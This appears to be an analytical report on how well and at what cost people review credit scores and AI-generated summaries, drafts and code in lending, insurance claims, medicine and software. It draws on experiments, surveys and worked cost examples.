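Committees failed to decide on 11% of applications when they had no score. When they had one, that share fell by 4.6 percentage points, or about 42%, and referrals to the regional manager fell by nearly half. The committees also spent 0.76 minutes (16%) more per application, mainly on applications that already took long to evaluate.

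Committees spent more time on applications when they had the score, but it saved time for regional managers and for officers who no longer had to revisit borrowers. A committee of three or four spent an additional 50 to 66 minutes of staff time for each application it would otherwise have left undecided. At a loan officer's wage, this costs about as much as 6 to 17 minutes of a regional manager's time. The bank probably saved money overall, because a second visit to the borrower could easily take an hour and also means another meeting. But Paravisini and Schoar did not measure how long visits or referrals took, and the bank's managers could describe those costs only in general terms.

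The experiment also separated the effect of the score's information from its effect on motivation. For some applications, the committee had to reach a provisional decision first, knowing it would see the score immediately afterwards. About three-quarters of the increase in decisions came before anyone had seen the score, and committees almost never changed a provisional decision.

Knowing that a score was coming therefore made people use what they already knew. Paravisini and Schoar can't say exactly why. Committee members may be more willing to decide when they can point to a score if the loan goes bad. They might also have been reluctant to look careless compared with the score. A lender could perhaps get some of this benefit by having a colleague check the committees' work at random, or through some other independent measure, but that would add to the cost of review.

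In the first month, committees reached decisions more often with the score than without it, by about eight points. By the third month, the difference had almost disappeared. The researchers think the committees had learned to guess the score from the file, which would mean the four-month average understates the initial effect.

The effect on loan quality is less certain. Within the experiment, loans approved with a score did not default significantly less often. The eight pilot branches had a default rate 1.2 points lower and a return on lending 1.5 points higher than similar branches outside the experiment, with no change in the number of loans. However, the estimate for defaults is only weakly significant, and eight branches is a small sample. There is no sign that the committees saved managers' time by making worse loans.

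### The EU's estimate for human oversight

Public estimates of oversight costs tend to be per system, not per decision. The European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) estimated the cost of the duties in the proposed AI Act based on how much time firms were expected to spend on the tasks each duty involves.

SQ Magazine's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Statistics* puts human oversight of one AI model at about €7,764 a year, out of €29,277 for all compliance duties under the Act. According to DataGuidance's *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%*, the Commission's study put compliance costs at 17% of total investment in AI. The two totals are consistent if a typical system costs about €172,000. SQ Magazine is a secondary source, so its figure is best treated as a rough estimate.

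Even as a rough indication, €7,764 is far too little to have a person check every decision. At €15 a case, it would cover 518 reviews a year, or about two each working day. A bank that receives 100,000 applications a year would need €1.5 million to review them all. The estimate makes more sense as the cost of someone monitoring the system and occasionally stepping in, which may be all that the AI Act requires of many lenders.

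The 408 position papers submitted to the Commission's consultation mentioned human oversight more often than any other duty, 109 times, but 344 of them did not explicitly discuss the costs of regulation.

Lenders can pass some of the cost of review on to their customers. A €15 review adds only 0.15% to a €10,000 loan, but borrowers also have to cover the reviews of applicants who don't get a loan. If a bank approves one in four of the applications it reviews, the cost is €60 per loan.

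## Whether people review fluent text as they review scores

Most reviewers studied so far saw a number, a colour or a recommended decision. Some reviewers now see paragraphs, such as the summary that Allianz's handlers read before paying claims for spoiled food.

Many of the reasons people rely on a system have little to do with the format of its output. A handler given three minutes per claim has the same limit whether the screen shows a score or a paragraph. If the system is right 95% of the time, agreeing with it is usually correct in either format, and the handler gets little practice at finding errors. naviHealth's case managers would have faced the same length-of-stay target if the software had described each patient in a paragraph instead of predicting a date.

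Checking a text differs from checking a score. A credit score is one number, which a lender can later compare with repayment. A generated summary may make 20 separate claims, and the insurer may never find out which were true. It can also omit a fact without leaving a visible gap. Unlike a score, it gives reasons, and it may read just as well when it is wrong.

No lending experiment seems to have tested whether loan officers catch errors in generated text, and it is unclear whether anyone has tested claims handlers. The closest lending research is *Unleashing the power of text for credit default prediction* (2025), which compares how well human-written and AI-refined texts predict default. Repayment can show whether those predictions are right, but not whether an officer would notice a mistake in the text. The experiments that test whether people notice such mistakes used doctors, freelancers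 and online workers.

### One claim file, handled twice

Suppose a 58-year-old man falls off a ladder on 3 March and claims on his accident insurance for an injured shoulder. His family doctor examines him on 12 March, and a scan a week later shows a torn tendon. His file has 60 pages. The insurer's software fails to read page 41, a badly scanned note from a walk-in clinic, dated 4 March, that records swelling and a weak arm.

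If the software produces a fraud score, the handler might see 78 out of 100. The insurer investigates anything above 70. The score is too high because the software counted nine days between the accident and the first treatment instead of one. She can't tell this from the score, but the score also gives her no grounds for refusing the claim, so she has to open the file to find some. If the screen lists the delay as the main factor, she can search for earlier treatment and will probably find page 41.

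If the software writes a summary, she reads that the man reported a fall on 3 March, that his family doctor examined him on 12 March, and that a scan showed a torn tendon. The summary adds that such tears are common at his age even without an injury, so the link to the fall is uncertain. She can check the report, the examination and the scan against the file, and all three match. To notice the error, she has to wonder what happened between 3 and 12 March and then read pages that the summary gave her no reason to open.

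The summary has one advantage over the bare score because it includes both dates, and an attentive handler could notice the gap between them. The microloan evaluators also did best when an algorithm's reasons were inconsistent. A summary is most dangerous when it omits the fact that would have contradicted its other statements, because those statements then appear consistent.

The insurer would also find it harder to measure mistakes in summaries than in scores. To check the scores, it could count how many claims with scores between 70 and 80 turned out to be fraudulent. Investigators make mistakes, so this is less reliable than checking whether borrowers repaid, but it produces a figure. To find out how often summaries omit something important, the insurer would have to pay people to read whole files.

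### Errors in the text and facts missing from it

*From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal drafting, calls a false statement in a text an error of commission and a missing fact an error of omission. A lawyer can check an invented citation against a legal database. But nothing in a draft points to a precedent the software missed, so the paper argues that a lawyer can find it only by redoing the work.

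Omissions are easier to notice when the reviewer knows the source well. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) studied beginners editing AI-written audio descriptions, which tell blind people what a video shows. Its findings suggest that a usable draft can help beginners fill in obvious omissions, but most left in some subtle errors, such as a misplaced circle in a description of a neuron. One draft mentioned chili sauce, a detail the software had taken from the video's YouTube description, which the editing screen did not show. A claims handler would have the same difficulty checking a summary that drew on records she could not open.

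AI reviewers have trouble with omissions too. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems look for them. The best system found 71 and the worst 30. Together they found 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions. Litvak did not count false alarms, so a system could have scored well by objecting to almost everything.

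*From Process to Evidence* goes further and argues that statistical methods do not apply to generated documents. Software that picks out relevant documents from a fixed collection has a measurable error rate, whereas each generated document is a separate piece of writing. An error rate cannot show whether a single document is wrong, just as a bank cannot tell from a 5% default rate whether a single applicant will repay. But an insurer could still draw 200 summaries at random, have people redo them from the files, and estimate how often the software leaves out a medical note. Unlike a bank counting defaults, it would first have to define a relevant omission and then pay for the reading.

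The correction rate also needs a clearer definition for text, because it could measure the share of errors fixed or the share of wrong summaries made fully correct. If a summary contains three errors and the handler fixes two, she has corrected 67% of the errors but still signed a wrong summary. The two measures are the same for a single score, which is one value to correct.

Even a low error rate per sentence can leave errors in many documents. In *What's Going On With Me*, researchers had GPT-4 rewrite hospital discharge letters so that patients could understand them. Of the 860 sentences it wrote, 31 (3.6%) were medically wrong. If errors occurred at random at that rate, about half of all 20-sentence letters would contain at least one. GPT-4 also added 24% of the sentences from outside the discharge letters, so a reviewer could not have confirmed them by comparing the two documents.

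### Judging a model's answers to difficult questions

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments on how well people judge a model that knows more than they do. They told participants that the model was usually but not always right. Each question had two possible answers. The topics were contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, so few participants could have relied on their own knowledge.

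In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions, one per topic. They chose an answer, discussed the question with GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and then chose again. The researchers had asked GPT-3.5 the questions directly beforehand, and it got three of each person's four right. Half of the participants also read model-written arguments for both answers before the conversation. Some participants knew they could earn a £6 bonus for questioning the model well, but this made no significant difference.

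Participants were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards. They would have done better by copying the model's original answers, which were 75% correct. They had some sense of when the model was wrong, since on average the conversation multiplied the odds they gave to its original answer by about 4.5 when that answer was right and 2.2 when it was wrong.

By a rough calculation from the figures, participants ended with the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions the model had got wrong, or 38%, and on about 82% of those it had got right. The 38% overstates how well they did, because in 20 of those 72 conversations the model itself changed to the correct answer. In another 40, participants got the model to contradict itself or worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways.

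The arguments for both sides did not significantly improve accuracy overall, but people who had read them did better when the model was wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison, so the result needs to be replicated. An insurer could try the same idea by having its software write the best case for paying a claim and the best case for refusing it, though this would help with page 41 only if the software had read that page.

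For the second experiment, Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers in the UK and paid them $17.50 for each of 48 questions. Participants first gave their own estimate, then read a reasoned answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using other AI tools. Half also received a list of questions that GPT-4 wrote to help them check its answer.

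The list did not improve accuracy, which was 73% among people who received it and 74% among those who did not. In the first of two recruitment rounds, people with the list did slightly worse than those without it. The difference disappeared in the second round, when participants also earned $15 for each correct answer. Experts thought that only about 40% of the suggested questions would lead non-experts in a useful direction.

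Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their research, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. A long answer contains many statements, and finding support for any of them may make the conclusion seem more likely. In the shoulder claim, the handler could likewise come to trust the conclusion more each time she finds that a date matches, even though the conclusion depends on a note she hasn't seen.

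Another explanation is that the available evidence was misleading on the questions GPT-4 got wrong. Ten more people answered the same 48 questions using only web searches and were right 73% of the time. If they failed on the same questions, misleading evidence may explain the errors better than reading order does. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 who saw GPT-4's answers, but a group of ten is too small to show that seeing the answers lowered people's scores.

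Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an earlier experiment in which people working with a model did better than people or the model alone. They found that people may have given their own answers when they knew the subject and accepted the model's when they did not. That fits the results for trade creditors, who gained most where they probably knew something the model didn't. It also suggests that a claims handler who knows nothing beyond the summary will add little by thinking harder about it.

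Neither experiment compared answers that included reasoning with answers that didn't, so they can't show how much of the reliance came from the text. They do show that people can spend 20 minutes checking a fluent answer and still do no better than if they had copied it.

### What changes how often people correct a suggestion

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested how 2,784 online workers in the United States checked figures on greenhouse gas emissions. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each with a figure that they were told came from an AI, and had to decide whether the figure was correct. The researchers had actually written the figures by hand, basing the mistakes on those that language models had made on the same kind of table.

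The researchers made the first three figures either all correct or all wrong to test whether first impressions mattered. They then measured performance on the other seven, four of which were wrong.

Participants who had to enter the right value whenever they rejected a figure rejected fewer figures than those who only had to mark a figure as wrong. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other factors. Beck and colleagues ask whether loan officers would react the same way if they had to justify each override in writing. If they did, an insurer or lender with a very accurate system might benefit from the requirement, because it would discourage more wrongful overrides than useful ones.

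Neither first impressions nor a bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants made a clear difference. Attitudes to AI mattered more. Sceptical participants were more accurate because they missed fewer errors, although they also rejected more correct figures. But four of the seven figures were wrong, a far higher share than a lender would tolerate. Scepticism helps when most outputs are wrong, but with a system that is wrong in 5% of cases, the same sceptics might do more harm than good.

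The type of error made the largest difference.

| What was wrong with the figure | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|
| Misspelt or invented value, such as two digits confused | 82% |
| Real value from the wrong year or category | about 77% |
| Value that broke the rules for what counts | 31% |

Participants had those rules at the bottom of the screen the whole time. One figure was correct but looked wrong to anyone who didn't know a technical distinction in emissions reporting, and participants also accepted it only 21% of the time. For insurance claims, this suggests reviewers would catch a wrong date far more often than a misread policy exclusion, though trained adjusters should know the rules better than online workers do.

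This task falls between reviewing a score and reviewing a text, because participants checked a single number but had the source beside it. Beck and colleagues could not include omissions in the task. The wrong figures were also always on the screen, whereas a reviewer of a long summary first has to find the statement that needs checking.

### Doctors who edit draft replies

The experiment closest to a professional signing generated text involved 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore and Washington area. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, the doctors reviewed 18 AI-written replies to invented patient messages and could edit them before sending. Four of the replies contained serious errors. One misspelt the name of a medicine, one gave outdated advice on Covid vaccination, one missed signs of a possible blood clot, and one treated a child's diabetic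 emergency as a stomach bug.

For each of the four errors, at least 13 of the 20 doctors missed it, and seven to nine sent the faulty reply unedited. Only one doctor corrected all four. Yet 90% said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

These figures also show that editing is a poor sign of careful checking. For each error, at least four doctors must have edited the reply but left the error in. An insurer that counted edited summaries would therefore overestimate how many errors its handlers catch. Similarly, how often a lender's officers agree with a score tells the lender little about how well they review it.

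Only 20 doctors took part, and they did not know the patients and faced no consequences. Medical Economics reports no comparison with doctors who answered the same messages without a draft, and some of the 20 might have missed the blood clot without one. The result is therefore weak evidence of how many errors the drafts caused, though it is strong evidence that professional review does not reliably remove errors.

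In everyday work, clinicians seem to use drafts much more sparingly. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* followed 100 clinicians in 14 specialties, working in Dutch, for 16 weeks. They started from the AI's draft in 58% of the 919 messages they sent. Only 43% of the messages that started from a draft kept more than a tenth of the suggested text, or about a quarter of all messages sent. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and also found that use was low in live trials and that clinicians almost always edited the drafts before sending them.

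Clinicians who discard a draft avoid its errors, but they may not have noticed any. They may have disliked the tone or found it quicker to write two sentences themselves. If drafts improve, clinicians will have fewer reasons to rewrite them, and more of the remaining errors could get through. The simulated replies may be a better guide to that situation, because most of them were fine.

Review has worked much better for some medical records. *For the record*, a review article on software that drafts clinical notes from speech, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in such notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Misheard words may be easy to spot, and a clinician who was at the appointment can remember what the patient said. A claims handler usually first learns of the events from the file or the summary. The article also warns that omissions in draft notes may be especially hard to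 identify, even though clinicians can remember the appointment.

### Length, fluency and confidence

Fluent writing may make people trust a text's content more, but there is little direct evidence of this. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) asked people with academic writing experience to edit abstracts written by either a person or an AI. Participants made far fewer edits to the AI's abstracts, mainly because of qualities of the text, such as readability, rather than their beliefs about AI. When they did not know who had written an abstract, they were also more confident in their edits to the AI's abstracts.

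The study was about writing quality, and a well-written abstract needs less editing. Editing less would be a problem only if people also checked the facts less carefully because the text read well. Testing this would require giving people a clumsy and a polished version of the same text, with the same false statement in both. In the emissions experiment, the errors people caught most often were misspelt or invented values. This is an indirect reason for concern, because a fluent text may contain fewer such errors to make a reader suspicious.

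The effect of length is even less certain. The review of patient messaging found that AI drafts were generally longer than clinicians' own replies. Longer texts contain more statements to check, so a reader with a fixed amount of time can spend less on each. But a longer summary of the shoulder claim might have included the clinic note. No experiment has clearly separated the effect of length on trust from that of the extra information.

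Researchers have studied stated confidence more, but mostly as a percentage beside a recommendation. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that neither showing the AI's confidence nor giving explanations made a significant difference to how well people and AI did together. These are averages over very different tasks, so they don't contradict the microloan experiments in which explanations helped. They are also weak evidence about wording, because readers can use a percentage to compare one case with another, whereas a phrase such as "the records clearly show" appears in the middle of an argument, where they may not treat it as a claim at all.

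### Better text with the same errors

Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis is also the main source for the idea that people and AI work well together on text. They collected experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that measured how well people alone, AI alone and both together performed. To compare different tasks, they used Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two averages divided by how much individual results vary.

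| Comparison | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Together, compared with people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Together, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, for decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

Participants chose from a fixed set of options in decision tasks and produced open-ended work, such as a text or an image, in creation tasks. The gain in creation tasks could be due to chance, since it is based on only 34 of the 370 results, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. MIT Sloan (2024), where the researchers work, said that teams of people and AI showed "much potential" in creative tasks.

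An insurer has to count the errors in generated letters before and after editing to learn whether its staff catch them. Higher grades for the edited letters aren't enough, because they can come from other improvements. Suppose graders give letters written by software an average of 70 points out of 100, and 78 after staff edit them. Suppose also that 10% of the software's letters cite the wrong policy clause. The staff could have earned the extra eight points by making the letters kinder and adding details about the customer, while leaving every wrong clause in place.

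Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a similar reason for the gain. In creative work, people can supply the idea or the specialised knowledge while the AI fills in the routine parts. When writing is divided this way, neither has to find the other's mistakes. The researchers also point out that a single measure of quality can hide rare but very damaging errors.

Claims handlers who work with generated text may still be doing a decision task rather than a creation task. A handler who reads a summary and then pays or refuses the claim is choosing between two options, so the results for decision tasks are probably more relevant. Editing a denial letter involves both kinds of task, because the letter is new text but the refusal behind it is a decision.

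Whether people or the AI did better alone mattered more than the type of task. When people did better, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI did better, adding people made its results worse (*g* = −0.54). In one set of experiments, people identifying fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. When the task was classifying photographs of birds, people scored 81%, the AI again scored 73%, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues think people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

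That would make human review less useful as models improve, but it does not always hold. Lu and Zhang's microloan evaluators improved the decisions of a machine that easily outperformed them when they worked alone.

### What newer models change

The experiments on people used older models or no model at all. The table shows who or what produced the outputs reviewers judged. The last column gives the share of wrong outputs for which reviewers ended with the right answer. For the doctors, it gives the share of errors they caught.

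| Experiment | Source of the output | Share of outputs that were wrong | Right despite the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recchia and colleagues, online participants | GPT-3.5, March 2023 version | 25% | 38% |
| Recchia and colleagues, freelancers | GPT-4, June 2023 version | 25% | Shown only in a chart |
| Beck and colleagues | Figures written by hand | 57% | 31% to 82%, by type of error |
| Doctors' draft replies | An AI that Medical Economics does not name | 22% | At most 35% for each error |

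Newer models probably make fewer errors. In one test in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), all 120 AI-written drafts about companies' financial statements were fully correct, so the researchers had no errors to study. But newer models still have problems. A Dartmouth team compared drafts from Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and three smaller models with doctors' real replies to patients, according to C4TBH's *AI drafted patient portal messages increase physician editing time*. One of the researchers said in Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) that "AI can sound like a doctor but not think like one." The drafts often left out relevant follow-up questions and added inaccurate details.

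The evidence on whether the remaining errors are harder to detect is indirect. Many of the people who recognized that GPT-3.5 was wrong did so by noticing that it contradicted itself. Recchia and colleagues warn that this would not work against a model whose false claims are consistent with one another. Omissions are the hardest errors to notice, and they could make up a larger share of the total as invented facts become rarer.

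In another experiment in *Counting the Bandages*, a recent model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, checked drafts for errors and could look up individual lines in the companies' accounts. It caught none of the faulty drafts without looking anything up, 32% with one look-up, 48% with three and all of them with nine. When the researchers told it that 3% of drafts were wrong, although the true figure was 30%, it made about seven fewer look-ups. The experiment shows that a competent reader can find nothing wrong with a faulty credit memo until they check the accounts, but it doesn't show how people would behave, because the reviewer was an AI.

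An insurer could separate the two effects in people by correcting pairs of summaries from an old and a new model, then removing the same medical note from both summaries in each pair. If handlers missed the omission more often in the new model's summaries, the writing would have made it harder to detect. The insurer could measure the models' ordinary error rates separately.

Customers could be better off with a new model even if handlers caught a much smaller share of its errors. Suppose the old model makes errors in 100 of 1,000 summaries and handlers correct 40% of them, which leaves 60. The new model makes errors in 20, and handlers correct only 10%, or two, which leaves 18. If handlers also introduce mistakes into more than two of the 980 correct summaries, the insurer would have fewer errors without their review.

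## What it costs to check generated text in lending and claims

Software can summarize a claim in seconds, but a handler who wants to be sure the summary is right has to trace every statement back to the claim file. This can take longer than writing the summary by hand, because the handler has to search for the page behind each statement instead of noting the facts while reading the file once. Even if every statement is correct, the handler has to read the file to know whether something important is missing.

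### A summary with 40 statements

Suppose a summary contains 40 statements, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrong. The chance that all 40 are right is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%, so about one summary in three contains at least one error. If a handler needs 1.5 minutes per statement to find and read the source, a full check takes her an hour. Writing the summary by hand would take her 45 minutes, with 30 minutes to read a 60-page file and 15 to write.

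She could check 10 statements at random in 15 minutes. Any given error would have a 25% chance of being among them. If all 10 are right, the chance that the summary contains an error falls only from 33% to 26%.

Random checks also don't make errors cheaper to find. At $30 an hour, a full check costs $30 and covers an average of 0.4 errors, or $75 per error. Checking 10 random statements costs $7.50 and covers an average of 0.1 errors, which is also $75 per error. The handler does better if she checks the statements that decide the payment, such as the date of the accident and the policy clause. If there are eight of these, checking them takes 12 minutes. In the formula for the value of review, choosing statements this way raises the loss that each correction avoids and lowers the cost of the review.

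Errors often occur together, because software that misreads a date may repeat the mistake throughout the summary. If wrong statements always came in groups of four within a summary, only 10% of summaries would contain any, and a random check of 10 statements in one of those summaries would include at least one of the four about 70% of the time.

### Links to the file

Reviewers spend some of their checking time finding the right page, and software can reduce this by linking each statement to its source. If a linked statement takes half a minute to check, checking all 40 takes 20 minutes, which is 25 minutes less than writing by hand.

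But the links lead only to pages the software used. In the shoulder claim described earlier, the software failed to read page 41, the clinic note that showed prompt treatment. The handler could follow every link, find every statement correct and still refuse a valid claim.

To rule that out, she would have to read the whole file, which takes 30 minutes. The software could then save her at most the 15 minutes of writing, and following the links would take longer than that.

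A list of the pages that no statement cites would solve part of the problem in less time. If the 40 statements cite 25 of the 60 pages, she can read the other 35 in 17.5 minutes. She would then find page 41, but might still miss a fact on a page that the summary cites for something else.

| What the handler does | Minutes | Wrong statements checked | Would she see page 41? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the summary by hand | 45 | – | Yes |
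| Checks all 40 statements, no links | 60 | All | Only by chance |
| Checks 10 at random, no links | 15 | A quarter on average | Only by chance |
| Checks all 40 with links | 20 | All | No |
| The same, and reads the uncited pages | 37.5 | All | Yes |
| The same, but reads the whole file | 50 | All | Yes |

These times are invented, and a handler who already knows the claim would be much faster. The table also assumes that the handler recognises a wrong statement when she checks it, but people in the experiments on generated text often didn't. Handwritten summaries contain mistakes too, especially if the writer skims the file.

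*Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) reports that an AI-written review of research seemed competent at first but had left out eleven of the papers the researchers had assigned. The researchers had a list of papers to compare it with. A claims handler may have a list of the documents in a file, but nobody has a list of the facts that matter.

### How insurers use generated text

*Generative AI Market Survey* (2026), by the EU's insurance authority, EIOPA, covers 347 insurers in 25 European countries. Nearly two-thirds already use generative AI, but most are still at the proof-of-concept stage. According to DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026), 64% of the uses are internal, such as analysing documents, extracting data and supporting decisions, and 36% deal with customers.

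XBRL International's *Insurers moving fast on GenAI with guardrails in place* (2026) describes strong human oversight as the norm among these insurers. Oversight could mean anything from spending an hour on the file to glancing at the screen.

Hollard, an Australian insurer, has tested software that condenses a claim's notes into one paragraph so staff can update customers. In iTnews' *Hollard Insurance pilots AI in claims division*, a Hollard manager says that without the software, staff can spend up to 15 minutes reading old notes, or just hope the last note is thorough enough. He says the software cut the time staff need to review a claim by 70%, and saved up to 25 to 35 minutes in some cases. Hollard was also considering the same approach for letters to customers.

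The manager said tests had found no invented or incorrect content. But the software was poor at recognising customers' feelings, so it sometimes missed signs that a customer might be vulnerable. This is an omission, because a customer's distress belongs in the summary, although he treats it as a question of usefulness rather than accuracy.

Hollard's trial also shows that staff without a generated summary don't always read the file carefully. If they would otherwise read only the last note, even an unchecked summary could improve what they tell customers. An update on a repair date is easy to correct the next day, so it needs much less checking than a refusal.

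Insurers use generative models for more sensitive work too. Joel Raedeke, an executive at the claims company Crawford, told the claims industry publication CLM that the models help find signs of depression or anxiety buried in injured workers' medical records. Crawford often sends the findings first to a supervisor or analyst, who decides which are credible enough to pass on to the adjuster. That protects adjusters from bad output but adds a second reader, who probably knows less about the claim than the adjuster. Raedeke also worries that an adjuster who receives a convincing plan for a claim will no longer think of the strategy as their own.

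Checking costs less when the software looks for things people have missed. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Claims Lose the Paper Chase as AI Gets to Work*, a system at the reinsurer Swiss Re produced more than 1,000 fraud alerts in its first year and found hundreds of chances to recover money that adjusters had overlooked. Hollard's software found a few claims where staff had applied the wrong excess, the part of a loss the customer pays. If a person has already read the file, the insurer is no worse off when the software misses something, so staff need to check only the alerts. The cost then depends on how many alerts are false, which the total number of alerts doesn't show.

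Some insurers also use AI for the first report of loss, the record they create when a customer reports an accident or damage. At the American insurer Lemonade, a chatbot handled 96% of these reports by the end of 2025, according to *You Know Who Really Hates AI?* (Taylor, 2026). An error at this stage can be particularly expensive because everyone who later works on the claim starts from that record.

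### Credit memos and loan documents

Banks use generative models to draft credit memos, which set out a company's finances and risks before the bank decides whether to lend. *How Taishin Bank used AI to amplify human expertise in credit analysis*, from Moody's, reports that the Taiwanese bank cut the time for each memo from 20 hours to four. A large European bank tested a Moody's system as a replacement for the outside supplier that wrote its memos.

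Moody's, which sells the software, doesn't say how much of the four hours Taishin's staff spend checking. Even if each report needed another four hours of checking, the bank would still save 12 hours. Much of the original work was collecting records from more than a dozen platforms, and a manager can check that an annual report was collected without redoing the search.

The same may be true of other loan paperwork. *TD's new AI agent shaves 15 hours off mortgage decisions* (Crosman, 2026) describes software that gathers missing documents and verifies data for mortgage applications. *How ConnectOne Bank uses AI to save time on admin work* (Lucy, 2026) reports that the New Jersey bank credits an AI agent with a 60% cut in the time it spends on document-related tasks. Time savings from fetching documents are more likely to last than those from reading them, because someone who gets a document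 faster can still read it.

A credit committee may also learn less from a generated memo about the work behind it. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, argues that reviewers of academic papers used to treat polished prose as a sign of effort and clear thinking, but can no longer do so because anyone can produce it on demand. A committee could likewise once assume from a detailed memo that an analyst had spent hours with the company's accounts, but now it may have to ask. Kostakos does not measure this effect, and a committee that questions the analyst in person can still quickly find out whether the analyst did that work.

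### Time left after checking

It is hard to find a study of a document-heavy profession that measures the net saving after someone has fully checked the generated text. Most studies report how much faster people, or the software, produce a draft.

*Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (2025) studied software that drafts applications for permission to test new drugs in people. It found that the software cut drafting time by about 97%, but experts still had to clarify the emphasis, check that the text was complete, and correct its terminology. The paper recommends the software for its speed rather than for lower labour costs.

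The total time saved by a 97% cut in drafting time depends on how long revision takes. Suppose experts used to spend 100 hours drafting an application and 60 revising it. Drafting would now take three hours. If revision still takes 60 hours, the total falls from 160 hours to 63, a saving of 61%. If revision takes 120 hours because the experts have to trace statements they didn't write, the total falls to 123 hours, a saving of 23%.

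An insurer's figures can also be misleading if one department saves time and another corrects the errors. Suppose automated intake saves 10 minutes on each of 100 claims, but 30 go to the wrong department and each takes an adjuster 20 minutes to sort out. The intake team records a saving of 1,000 minutes, but the company saves only 400.

### Complaints from claims adjusters

Glassdoor found that 98% of claims adjusters' comments about AI on its job-review site between June 2025 and May 2026 were negative, compared with 53% across all jobs (Claims Journal, 2026).

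One reviewer wrote that staff often spend 15 to 20 minutes correcting AI mistakes because supervisors don't verify anything. Ahmad Jackson, a former employee of a large insurer, told Taylor that AI intake there misclassified many claims and sent them to the wrong adjusters. He also found invented details in claim summaries, sometimes only after he had repeated them to claimants or their lawyers, who blamed him. Sandy Avina, a consultant and former adjuster, said that a smudged document or a missing point in a medical summary can lead to a wrong payout.

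These accounts are useful evidence of how the errors reach adjusters and customers, but they can't show how common the errors are or whether the software takes more time than it saves. If a summary saves an adjuster 30 minutes and correcting it takes 20, the tool still saves 10 minutes, though the adjuster may well remember only the time spent on corrections. Jackson himself finds AI helpful for simple tasks such as extending a customer's car rental.

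The 98% is not an error rate either. People choose whether to write a review, so the comments are not representative of the workforce (Axios, *When AI messaging outruns the implementation*, 2026). Glassdoor found comments about AI by keyword and counted each as positive if it appeared under a job's "pros" and critical if it appeared under "cons", so an adjuster who listed "not enough AI tools" as a con would presumably count as a critic.

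Fear of losing work may also explain many of the comments. Taylor reports that employment of American adjusters fell by 21% between May 2025 and May 2026, and Glassdoor's economist told her that workers are more hostile to AI in their reviews when they expect layoffs. Carrier Management (2026) lists job replacement, pressure to use the tools and damage to the quality of the work among the main reasons for the hostility. Better evidence could come from a tool that regulators are testing in 12 American states to assess how insurers use AI.

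### Twice as much code per reviewer

The best evidence on how faster writing affects review comes from software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double output within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect.

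The average active developer proposed 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. AI may not have caused the whole increase. The main estimate from He and colleagues is that AI raised each developer's output by about 46%, and other methods give smaller figures. But reviewers had to deal with the extra changes whatever the cause.

| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total number of changes | 1 | 3.1 times as many |
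| Developers acting as reviewers | 1 | 1.5 times as many |
| Changes per reviewer | 1 | 2.0 times as many |
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes with a reviewer's written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that software reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The typical change had also grown, from 35 lines to 61, so reviewers' reading load more than doubled.

Reviewers together reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, though the share of changes they reviewed fell. For every 100 changes at the start, there were 310 by the end. The number people reviewed rose from about 89 to 211, the number they commented on rose from about 39 to 65, and the number no person reviewed rose from about 11 to 99. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved twice as many without comment.

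Changes written with AI also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to approval than similar-sized changes by the same developer. That time includes waiting, so it doesn't show how long people spent reading.

The obvious signs of bad code did not increase. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps the automated reviewers caught enough errors, or many of the human reviews had never caught much. Some defects may also take longer to appear. He and colleagues see no evidence of a sudden drop in quality but can't rule out a slower one.

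### What carries over to claims

Storms and accidents determine how many customers need to claim, so making text easier to produce doesn't increase claims the way it increased code. But an insurer that expects software to save time can employ fewer people. If the number of claims had stayed the same while adjuster employment fell by 21%, each remaining adjuster would have had about 27% more claims to handle. As with code, there would be a risk that reviewers with more to check approve more without reading.

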